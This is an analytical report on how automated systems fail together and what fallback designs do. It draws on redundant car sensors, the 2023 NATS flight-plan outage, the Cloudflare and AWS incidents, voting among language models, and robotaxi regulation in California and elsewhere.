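A reduced mode keeps a system working with less information. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car whose sensors reach only half as far can still stop within that range at about 70% of its earlier speed, ignoring reaction time. In an example from Stolte and colleagues, a car with faults in its duplicated sensing can stay in a safe state and keep driving, but with lower performance. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) recommends such fail-degraded designs where full redundancy is unnecessary or too expensive.

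### What a second channel is worth

Suppose that each channel is unavailable one time in a thousand and that either can do the whole job. If their failures are independent, both are down one time in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures are common to both (a beta factor of 0.05), the probability is

$$(0.95 \times 0.001)^2 + 0.05 \times 0.001 \approx 51 \text{ in a million}.$$

| Arrangement | Time out of service | Per year |
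| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 1,000 in a million | 8.8 hours |
| Two channels, independent failures | 1 in a million | 32 seconds |
| Two channels, 5% common failures | 51 in a million | 27 minutes |
| Three channels, 5% common to all | 50 in a million | 26 minutes |

The second channel still cuts the time out of service by a factor of about 20, but the designers may have expected a factor of a thousand. A third identical channel adds almost nothing, so money is better spent on reducing the 5% of failures that the channels share.

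The calculation also assumes that the system always detects a fault and switches over. If a channel's self-check misses one fault in a hundred, the channel in control will have an undetected fault 10 times in a million. This is ten times the figure for two independent channels, and an undetected fault may do more harm than an outage.

### Redundancy in driverless cars

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* examines a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. The 2021 study describes one normal mode and three fallback modes, with the fallback depending on the failure. In one, the second channel takes over after the first fails. The car's drive unit may go silent because the designers consider this safe, which it usually is for a single car.

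*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes designs with two different channels on separate computing platforms. One design adds a third, fail-degraded channel with access to backup brakes and steering.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn et al., 2020) describes a simple last-resort stop for cars that still works if the electronics fail. Every quarter of a second, the car's computer calculates how hard the car should brake if the electronics failed at that moment, and sets a hydraulic valve accordingly. If they do fail, stored pressure applies the brakes at that setting while the steering holds its current angle. Engineers have built a prototype of the hydraulics in a Volkswagen Golf.

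This backup shares almost nothing with the main system after the failure, but the car brakes blindly, relying on its last prediction of where everyone else would be. At 160 km/h, even hard braking takes about five seconds, so the prediction is that old by the time the car stops. The backup also still stops the car, so it wouldn't keep the road clear if a common trigger disabled the electronics in many cars.

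Driverless cars have a harder job than automatic landing systems. An autopilot needs to keep working for a few seconds, towards a runway that controllers keep clear, while a car may need several minutes to reach a safe place among unpredictable people. Duplicate equipment also wouldn't have prevented most of the stops in the San Francisco blackout, because nearly all the cars could still drive. They needed a safe way to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out without waiting for a remote worker.

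### One flight plan and two identical systems

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, a single flight plan shut down both systems that process flight plans for British airspace. The systems belonged to NATS, the country's main air traffic control company, and had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reconstructs the failure.

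An airline had filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. The NATS software then looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point but rejected the first two candidates for the exit point because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, with the code DVL. That code was in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

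According to this match, the aircraft would leave British airspace long before it entered. The software treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected the system. Its designers had intended this response, to keep bad data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The plan then stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected a system, it received the plan again and shut down. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS didn't ask the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it took no more than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to remove that one plan from the queue.

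In the meantime, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with a typical 800 in a busy period. NATS first limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, and two hours later cut the limit to 30. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the shutdown protected aircraft in the air.

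The panel and NATS still disagree about whether the software should have set the plan aside and continued. NATS argues that the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or many. Frequentis Comsoft adds that later messages may update an earlier plan, so losing one can corrupt the rest. The panel heard both arguments but concluded that the design should have contained the bad data better, for example by quarantining it.

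The panel's view seems right. A program could set aside one implausible plan, hold any later messages about that flight, and shut down only if several more implausible plans followed. At the very least, the backup should not have received data that had just shut down the main system, and the manufacturer agrees in hindsight. Both companies say the backup was mainly there for hardware failures. An identical copy is a good choice for those.

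NATS had foreseen part of the problem. Its design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes, of which there are more than 3,000 worldwide, but the programmers missed the necessary logic. The software had processed over 15 million plans before one met all the conditions that exposed the omission, so more testing with ordinary plans probably would not have revealed it.

### Fail open, fail closed or keep the old data

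When a system breaks, it can block everything (fail closed) or let everything through (fail open). A lock should fail closed on a bank vault but open on a fire exit. Software companies face the same choice whenever they put a safety check between people and a service.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had such a failure on 18 November 2025. Its software uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, the model receives a new file listing the features it should use. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare distributed the file across its network, and machines running the newer version of the software returned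 error pages for traffic that depended on the bot check.

The older version kept running, but it gave every request a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block suspected bots therefore blocked many real people, while those that didn't use it were unaffected. A default value that looks neutral can make a service fail closed for some customers and open for others.

At first, the faulty file appeared only intermittently because only part of the database had received the change. The network kept recovering and failing, and staff suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once staff had restored an older version of the file.

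Failing open would have been better for the bot check, since a few hours of extra bots do less harm to most websites than an outage. Failing closed was better for Cloudflare's login service, which also failed that day. Users could not log in, but nobody got past the check without permission.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, an account of the changes it completed in 2026, describes an approach the company calls "fail stale", in which software that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. Only if there is no good file does the software fail open or closed, whichever staff have decided in advance is better for that product. The company now also introduces most configuration changes gradually, so that monitoring can catch a bad file while it affects only a small part of the traffic. In April 2026, more than 200 employees practised working through an outage that cut off their usual tools.

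### Backups that run only in an emergency

Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has a more general objection to emergency backups. His paper *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* uses "fallback" more narrowly than this report does, for a different mechanism that produces the same result. He argues that fallback code rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for years, until a moment when much else is already going wrong.

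His main example is an outage around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show delivery times next to products, and each web server kept a local copy of these times, called a cache, to avoid overloading the central database. If a cache failed, its server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide because they used the same database. Without this fallback to the database, customers would have lost only the delivery times.

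Like a robotaxi's stop, the backup was safe when one server used it but harmful when all of them used it at once, so testing one server would not have revealed the danger. If the caches normally answered 19 of every 20 queries, losing them would have multiplied the load on the database by 20.

Gabrielson prefers to make the main system more reliable and to use backups all the time. A service might send every request to three servers and act as soon as two have answered. The load then stays the same when one server fails, and engineers notice a broken server during normal operation.

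His advice can conflict with the advice to build backups differently. The NATS backup could take over within seconds, but it failed because it was an exact copy of the main system. A different program might have handled the flight plan, but if it ran only once every few years, nobody could trust it. Running a different backup continuously on real work and comparing its results with the main system's would provide both benefits, but this option costs the most.

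### Running on the last good state

Amazon also designs services to keep working as before when something they depend on fails, which AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* calls static stability. Each server keeps a local copy of the information it needs, such as where to send data. If the central system that issues updates breaks, the server keeps working without them.

An AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 tested this in practice. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that a fault removed the network address of a major database service in Northern Virginia. For about 14 hours customers had trouble starting new servers, but servers already running stayed healthy throughout.

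Other protections worked less well. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account check if the check returned no response. That night the check returned wrong responses instead, so the site blocked legitimate customers. Automatic health checks also took working equipment out of service, because new servers were joining before their network connections were ready. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off the automatic removals.

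The last good state can also expire. Some AWS data warehouses used temporary credentials. When these expired, automatic software tried to replace the servers but couldn't start new ones, so the warehouses became unavailable, some until the next day. Similarly, NATS had stored four hours of processed flight plans, but aircraft change speed and route, and NATS estimates that after about two hours there would be more changes than staff could enter by hand.

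A car can use yesterday's map for a while, but it can't rely on a traffic light it saw 30 seconds ago to decide whether to cross now. Designers therefore need to set a time limit for each kind of information, much as a ride-through rule sets how long equipment must endure a disturbance. They also need to choose what happens when the limit expires. If every unit received its last update at the same moment and has the same limit, they will all stop together.

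Old information helps when updates stop arriving and conditions stay much the same, but an emergency often changes conditions too. After an earthquake, a robotaxi could keep driving by its last good map even though some of the bridges on it had collapsed.

### What can back up a learned model?

The most obvious backup for a learned model is another model. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes combining the outputs of a neural network, a decision tree and a set of fixed rules by vote. It also suggests training copies of one network on different data, on the grounds that such copies are known to make independent errors.

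The evidence that separately written programs fail independently is poor. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea of having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Too many of their 27 versions failed on the same inputs for the failures to be independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied their test to programs written by AI agents. Most versions never failed, but the failures of the rest again overlapped more than chance would explain. The overlap was weaker across the whole set than among programs in the same language, so using several programming languages may help somewhat.

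Language models share wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, which suggests that they have the same weakness. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that polling several answers can be no better than using one and can even reinforce a shared misconception.

Voting may still be worthwhile when failures overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring a vote's improvement as a share of what it would be if the versions failed independently. For example, if three versions each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, a majority vote would fail 2.8% of the time. If the vote instead fails 8.2% of the time, it delivers a quarter of the expected improvement. A hospital could use this figure to decide whether a second model is worth buying.

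Even different models can fail together if they receive the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared measurements as examples, and argues that debate between the models does not solve the problem. If mud covers a car's only camera, every model that uses it is affected, so a second sensor may be more useful than a second model.

Simple rules are a more promising backup because they don't depend on training data. A rule that brakes for any radar echo within the stopping distance works even if the object is unlike anything in the training set. But it may brake for harmless objects, and if it can only brake, it brings back the problem of simultaneous stops. A useful rule has to keep some of the service running, for example by following the lane slowly to the next exit. Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven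 Autonomous Vehicles*, expect a combination of learned and rule-based object recognition to be more robust, but they give no measurements. There seems to be no published figure for how often a learned model and its simple backup fail on the same inputs in an emergency.

The third option is to use people as the backup. When a single flight plan shut down both NATS computers, staff kept working by typing in plans themselves, which is good evidence that people can fail differently from software. Nobody reported a safety incident, but the staff managed less than a tenth of the normal volume. People can still share a model's blind spots if they see only what it shows them. A radiologist who looks at the original scan is a more independent backup than one who reads the model's summary.

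### The price of keeping going

Hardware is the easiest cost to calculate. AWS runs many services in three separate groups of data centres and wants any two to be able to carry the full load. Each group therefore needs enough capacity for half the load, so the company buys 50% more than it needs on an ordinary day. With six groups, the extra would be 20%.

Staff can cost more than computers. NATS estimates that replacing 80% of its software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The backup would pay for itself only if it prevented a failure like the one in 2023 every seven to nine years. NATS also expects so much typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that a full manual backup was not justified, but asked the company to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving. NATS does have a second, different program for its most safety-critical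 systems, including radar and radio. It considers the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second program the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere.

Each added part makes testing harder. If ten components can each be working or broken, there are 1,024 combinations, without counting the order in which they fail. The study of the BMW design made this manageable by assuming that the fallback works equally well whatever caused the failure, but the NATS backup shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

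Backup copies of a program can also cause failures by conflicting with each other. AWS ran three copies of the program that kept a database's network addresses up to date, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. In October 2025, one copy fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address and caused an outage.

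The most serious drawback is that a system can do harm by continuing to act on wrong information. If NATS had let the software pass on every flight plan it could not interpret, controllers might have received a false route for an aircraft. A system that keeps working therefore still needs to be able to reject bad inputs, with a limit on how many it may reject before a person takes over.

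## How can operators and regulators prevent everything stopping at once?

By the afternoon of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo knew that traffic lights were failing in the city, but its cars kept asking remote staff about one junction at a time. Some of the cheapest remedies for simultaneous fallback involve sharing what a company already knows or having its staff act sooner. Other remedies limit how many units one event can stop, or prepare people to take over by hand.

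### Telling the fleet about a blackout

Waymo told California's utilities commission in January 2026 that it can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region should then treat a dark traffic signal as normal, rather than as an oddity that may call for a check. ABC7 News reports that Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said at the city's hearing in March that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights.

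The mark only has to eliminate enough requests for staff to keep up. In the earlier queue example, twelve requests arrived each minute and staff could answer ten. Removing a quarter of the requests leaves nine, so no queue forms.

But a long power cut can also take down the mobile network that carries the mark to the cars, so the company should send it early, and the cars should keep it for a set time if they lose contact. The mark also relaxes a safety check for every car in the region at once. If staff mark the wrong district, or forget to remove the mark when the power returns, all the cars there will act on the same false information, so they should still obey any working traffic light they detect.

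### Alarms on requests for help

Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. In December the company suspended rides about 55 minutes after the surge began. If the backlog grew by two cars a minute, as in the same example, 110 cars would have been waiting by then, compared with 20 after ten minutes.

An alarm's threshold and time window affect how often it sounds by chance and how quickly it warns staff. Suppose requests normally average five a minute and arrive independently. An alarm that sounds whenever at least 12 arrive in one minute will go off by chance about eight times a day, and staff will soon ignore it. One that sounds only when at least 60 arrive in five minutes will almost never go off by chance, but it will warn staff a few minutes later.

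This kind of alarm can miss a radio link failure, because stranded cars can't send requests and the count goes down. The control centre needs a second alarm for cars that have stopped transmitting. Someone also has to decide in advance what follows an alarm, such as suspending new rides once 20 cars are waiting. Otherwise a manager must weigh revenue that would certainly be lost against a queue that might still clear.

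The order in which staff answer requests matters too. Smith suspects, though he calls this speculation, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Staff should answer a request from a car blocking a fire station's exit before one from a car stopped at the kerb, even if the kerb request came first.

### Have later events tested Waymo's changes?

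No comparable blackout seems to have occurred since December 2025, so neither the blackout mark nor the alert has had a public test under the conditions Waymo designed it for. The company's wider emergency response performed poorly during the gridlock of 4 July 2026.

More than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront for the fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* describes advance planning and a geofence, a virtual boundary meant to manage the traffic. Cars still stalled in travel lanes, city shuttle buses got stuck in the same congestion, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of the disabled cars. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) cites a report by the broadcaster KQED that Waymo cars were struggling before the fireworks began. An alarm for dead traffic lights would not have gone off, but a broader alarm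 might have given staff time to act.

According to Barmann, Waymo responded that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. This is some evidence that crowds alone don't overwhelm the fleet, but it is weak evidence about emergencies, because organisers plan such events for months and traffic around them usually keeps moving.

### Stopping where the way stays clear

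A fleet can also do less harm by stopping in better places. In the traffic model by Vivek and colleagues, six disabled cars in each lane of a two-lane road, spread at random along a kilometre, block it completely 64% of the time. If all twelve stop in the right-hand lane, the other lane stays open. Even without a radio link, each car can follow a rule to stop in the right-hand lane.

A rule that cars must stop in the right-hand lane achieves nothing on a one-lane street, and on other streets buses may stop in that lane. Pulling over to the kerb is better, but kerb space is limited. At six metres each, a thousand cars need about six kilometres of kerb, and parked cars already fill most of the kerb in a city.

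In pictures of the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car that a remote worker clears to proceed may be stuck until the car in front moves. Smith doubts that companies can resolve such a jam if their systems treat each car as independent, since someone has to work out which car must leave first.

### Staggered and varied thresholds

German engineers spread out the frequencies at which their solar inverters switched off, and a fleet could similarly vary its stopping rule from car to car. In the earlier example of an emergency with a 10% chance of error, total harm was lowest when 22.5% of the units stopped. Each car could draw a random number and stop only if the number fell in the lowest 22.5% of the range. In a fleet of a thousand, about 200 to 250 cars would then usually stop, without needing to communicate with each other.

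This approach requires each car to detect that it is in a shared emergency, which is difficult. When only one car is uncertain, stopping does 1 unit of harm in that example and carrying on does 10, so the car should stop. If the company varied the thresholds permanently, some cars would take bad risks every day to prepare for a rare event. The company would also find it hard to explain to an injured pedestrian that the car had kept going because of a randomly assigned threshold.

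Varying the timing is easier to defend, because it doesn't make any car less careful. Cars could wait a random time before repeating an unanswered request, as computers are already programmed to do when they reconnect to a server after an outage. Stored maps and passwords could expire at different hours in different cars. This helps with short disturbances, but if the trigger lasts all night, every car will eventually reach its limit and stop.

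### Limiting how much one trigger can stop

A company can also split its fleet into groups that share as little as possible, with separate software versions, control centres and mobile networks. The table uses the earlier example of a thousand cars, in which a common trigger stops each car once in 10,000 hours and harm grows with the square of the number of cars stopped. The last column assumes that half of the triggers, such as floods, still stop every group.

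| Number of groups | Expected harm per hour, all triggers separate | Expected harm per hour, half the triggers shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 4 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |

When some triggers affect every car, splitting the fleet further helps little. Engineers must also test several versions, and cars on the oldest one wait longer for safety fixes. Releasing each update gradually provides much of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. If a faulty update reaches only a tenth of the fleet before someone notices, the harm under the same assumption is 1% of what it would have been had the update reached every car.

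In a flood or a blackout, the number of cars in the affected district matters most. A cap on the company's total fleet would not limit that number, and ten cars were enough to block streets in North Beach. San Francisco now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo. But cars kept out of one area still have to fit on the streets around it, as the July 4 gridlock showed.

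A hospital group could set a similar limit for language models by sending no more than half its requests to any one provider. If one provider failed, the group would keep at least half its service, as long as its other providers didn't depend on the same data centre.

### Practised manual operation

When automation stops anyway, people have to do its work, and they need to have practised. With robotaxis, the first job is to move the cars. In the blackout, answers from remote staff got nearly all of them going again. If the mobile network had failed and someone had needed to visit each of the 829 cars, 50 crews each moving three cars an hour would have taken about five and a half hours, assuming they could get through the traffic.

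Police and firefighters can also move a car with a manual override. After July 4, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that these overrides had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). It isn't clear whether the equipment failed or people didn't know how to use it. Regular drills on a real car would reveal either problem.

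Drills can also test the control room. Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, argued in a co-written paper that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Officials shouldn't wait for a real emergency, the paper argued, to learn whether companies can meet their obligations (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025). A company could feed several hundred artificial requests into its remote-assistance system one evening, with only the usual staff on duty, and measure the longest wait. The staff shouldn't know the date, and real requests would need priority. Even a good drill covers only the emergencies its planners thought of, which probably wouldn't have included flat batteries after a fireworks show.

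Hospitals and call centres could switch off their software for one shift and see how far the work falls behind. Patients and callers would wait longer during the exercise. Starting on a quiet shift, with the software ready to be switched back on, would reduce the risk. But a drill on a quiet shift would reveal little about how staff would manage in an emergency, so later drills would have to be harder.

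### Restarting in stages

Restarting every car at once can overwhelm the same staff who handled the stop. Some rules require a person to approve each car before it leaves the minimal risk condition. If 829 cars need approval at once and staff handle ten a minute, the last car waits about 83 minutes. A staged restart lets the company begin with cars that block a road and leave those at the kerb until later, though it doesn't shorten the total time. If the original fault returns during a staged restart, it also affects fewer cars.

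Waymo did some of this in December. It told its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back to the depots "in waves". The next day it resumed service everywhere except in limited areas still without power, where riders may have needed transport most.

### Leaving before the storm

Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service on 23 November 2026, but this stop was very different in practice from the one that left cars standing at dark junctions. The company had discussed the forecast with the city for several days, and it chose to stop at 4 AM, when few people travel. It told riders through its app and promised a gradual return, the Los Angeles Times reports. No car had to abandon a trip or find a parking place in the rain.

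On 18 November, by contrast, Waymo paused service only after some cars had got stuck, Engadget reported. Withdrawing cars to the depot early avoids nearly all the obstruction and leaves remote staff and police with nothing to clear, but passengers still lose the service.

The loss of service mattered because of its timing. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes Mayor Lurie's advice to residents to use Monday, if they could, for errands and Thanksgiving travel, since the highest tides would come on Tuesday and Wednesday. Waymo may well have been right to stop before the flooding started, but it stopped before dawn that Monday, so its riders could not use it for the trips Lurie had recommended.

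### Who carries the lost service?

When robotaxis stop in San Francisco, people can still take a bus or a car with a human driver. This will get harder as robotaxis provide more rides. If they provide a tenth of rides and all their passengers switch to human drivers, demand on those drivers rises by about 11%. If robotaxis provide half, demand doubles, and at four-fifths it becomes five times as high. By then many human drivers will have found other jobs, and some of those who remain will stay home in a storm.

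Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from big events might work in the short term in some situations but couldn't be a permanent answer. A janitor still has to get home at night, he said, and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. He also cites a US Department of Transportation advisory committee, since disbanded, that recommended in 2024 studying how a loss of skills or labour would affect an evacuation.

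A city could make a company arrange substitute transport before it pauses service, for example by paying a taxi firm or the bus operator to keep drivers available. This would be expensive for an event that happens a few times a year, and the substitutes might be busy with their own passengers. But if the company pays nothing, riders and the public transport they turn to bear the cost, and the company has too little reason to build cars that can keep working in heavy rain.

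### What the parties want

The utilities commission asked Waymo whether the blackout raised safety or reliability issues for its current rulemaking on robotaxi services. In January, Waymo answered no, arguing that its cars had recognised dead signals in the vast majority of situations and that it had already identified improvements. That argument was reasonable if the blackout exposed a single defect that one repair could fix. It looks weaker since July 4, when the fleet blocked streets again, for a different reason.

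Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, the two safety specialists who criticised Waymo after the blackout, want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, Insurance Journal reports. Waymo's explanation supports their proposal, since the company said it was refining its confirmation check to match its current scale. Choosing the size is hard because a thousand cars spread across a state may be less of a problem than fifty in one narrow district. The condition should probably depend on the number of cars per district and the staff available to help them.

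In addition to permit conditions, Smith and Wansley want emergency plans that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, roads blocked by the cars, and a population that depends on the cars. They also want to involve local officials, who Smith thinks are often well informed but have little power. Lost communications are the hardest of these conditions to plan for, because they would disable the blackout mark and leave remote workers unable to help.

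Lurie, who supported Waymo when he took office, asked the state in July to make companies keep disabled cars out of travel lanes, adapt their routes during emergencies, share live data with the city, and show through testing before deployment that their fleets can handle a major disruption. Less than a month later, the utilities commission approved Waymo's January application to expand across 18 counties. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026) reports that this will more than triple the company's service area around the two cities. Waymo says it will expand gradually.

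A regulator could combine these proposals by requiring a simulated mass stop before a company first puts a large number of cars in a city, and again each time that number doubles.

### California's rules

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) added three sections on autonomous vehicles to the state's vehicle code. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations in spring 2026 that partly implement the bill. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that some of the regulations took effect immediately and others will follow in stages.

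The police can now issue a notice to a company when its car breaks a traffic rule. This power and the rules on manual overrides and remote staff training all deal with one car at a time.

Two other provisions matter more when many cars stop. The first requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Two or three dedicated staff could probably have promptly answered the 31 calls that dispatchers made during the blackout, unless many other callers were using the same line. The rule will help most if companies staff the hotline separately, because a hotline that shares its staff with remote assistance will be slowest during a mass stop.

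Local emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. If it doesn't comply, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This is the closest California comes to a rule about simultaneous stops, since it applies to every car in the area at once. But the two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, and the rule includes no test of whether several hundred cars could leave through dark junctions. In the blackout, Waymo's cars needed hours to get off the streets.

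The DMV can also impose targeted restrictions on a company, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. It could presumably use this power to cap the number of cars in a district, but officials would have to recognise the danger before an incident occurred.

The utilities commission opened its rulemaking, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. It was still under way on 30 June 2026, when a judge called it a separate proceeding at a hearing on children riding alone (California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026)). The commission does not appear to have issued a final decision since, or any new rule requiring tests of a mass stop.

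Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, complains that Waymo's reports to the commission hide from the public how long stoppages last and where its cars stop away from the kerb. She writes as a campaigner for public transport, but the complaint is fair. The commission could publish the largest number of cars stopped at the same moment in each district, which would tell the public a great deal about the risk without revealing much about Waymo's business.

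A California bill, SB 1246, proposed requiring at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, and local technicians who could reach an incident within ten minutes. The 829 cars in the blackout would have needed 276 remote workers, which would probably have been enough to prevent the queue. On an ordinary day, by Goodall's estimate of one request per vehicle every 397 hours, the same cars would generate about two requests an hour. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the ratio ignores how often cars need help. The ratio would indeed be wasteful, but basing it on average demand would be just as wrong, because staff have to cope with the peak. Letting trained employees leave other work during a surge would be cheaper than paying them to wait for one.

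The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the companies on 8 July 2026 about driverless cars that enter emergency scenes or block ambulances. A single car can cause either problem. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards that would also cover robotaxis backing up intersections, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

### China, the United Nations and the European Union

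After about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in Wuhan, Chinese authorities suspended new licences, barred companies from adding vehicles to their fleets and called for a review. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported the freeze on 29 April. The freeze keeps the number of cars that could stop at once from growing, but the existing cars stay on the road with any fault they share. It also doesn't test those cars, although the review could lead to a test.

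The planned United Nations regulation on automated driving is mainly about whether a type of vehicle is safe enough to approve. The draft that SAE criticised in April 2026 treats fallback as an action by an individual vehicle. A manufacturer could demonstrate a good fallback on a test track without anyone assessing how a thousand cars stopping at once would affect a city. The draft also lacks a duty to report unsafe stops, which would make it hard for regulators to notice that many cars had stopped badly in the same hour.

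The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of systems, including safety components in power and water supply and software that ranks emergency calls, though cars have their own approval rules. Once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Halting counts as the safe outcome under the article, which is sensible for one faulty system. But if every hospital using the same model stops it on the same morning, safety depends on how many staff are free.

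Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but doesn't specify when a system should keep working or stop. A provider could satisfy both articles by testing one system at a time. But because Article 15 refers to interaction with other systems, a technical standard could require more, such as a test in which all of a provider's customers lose the model at once.
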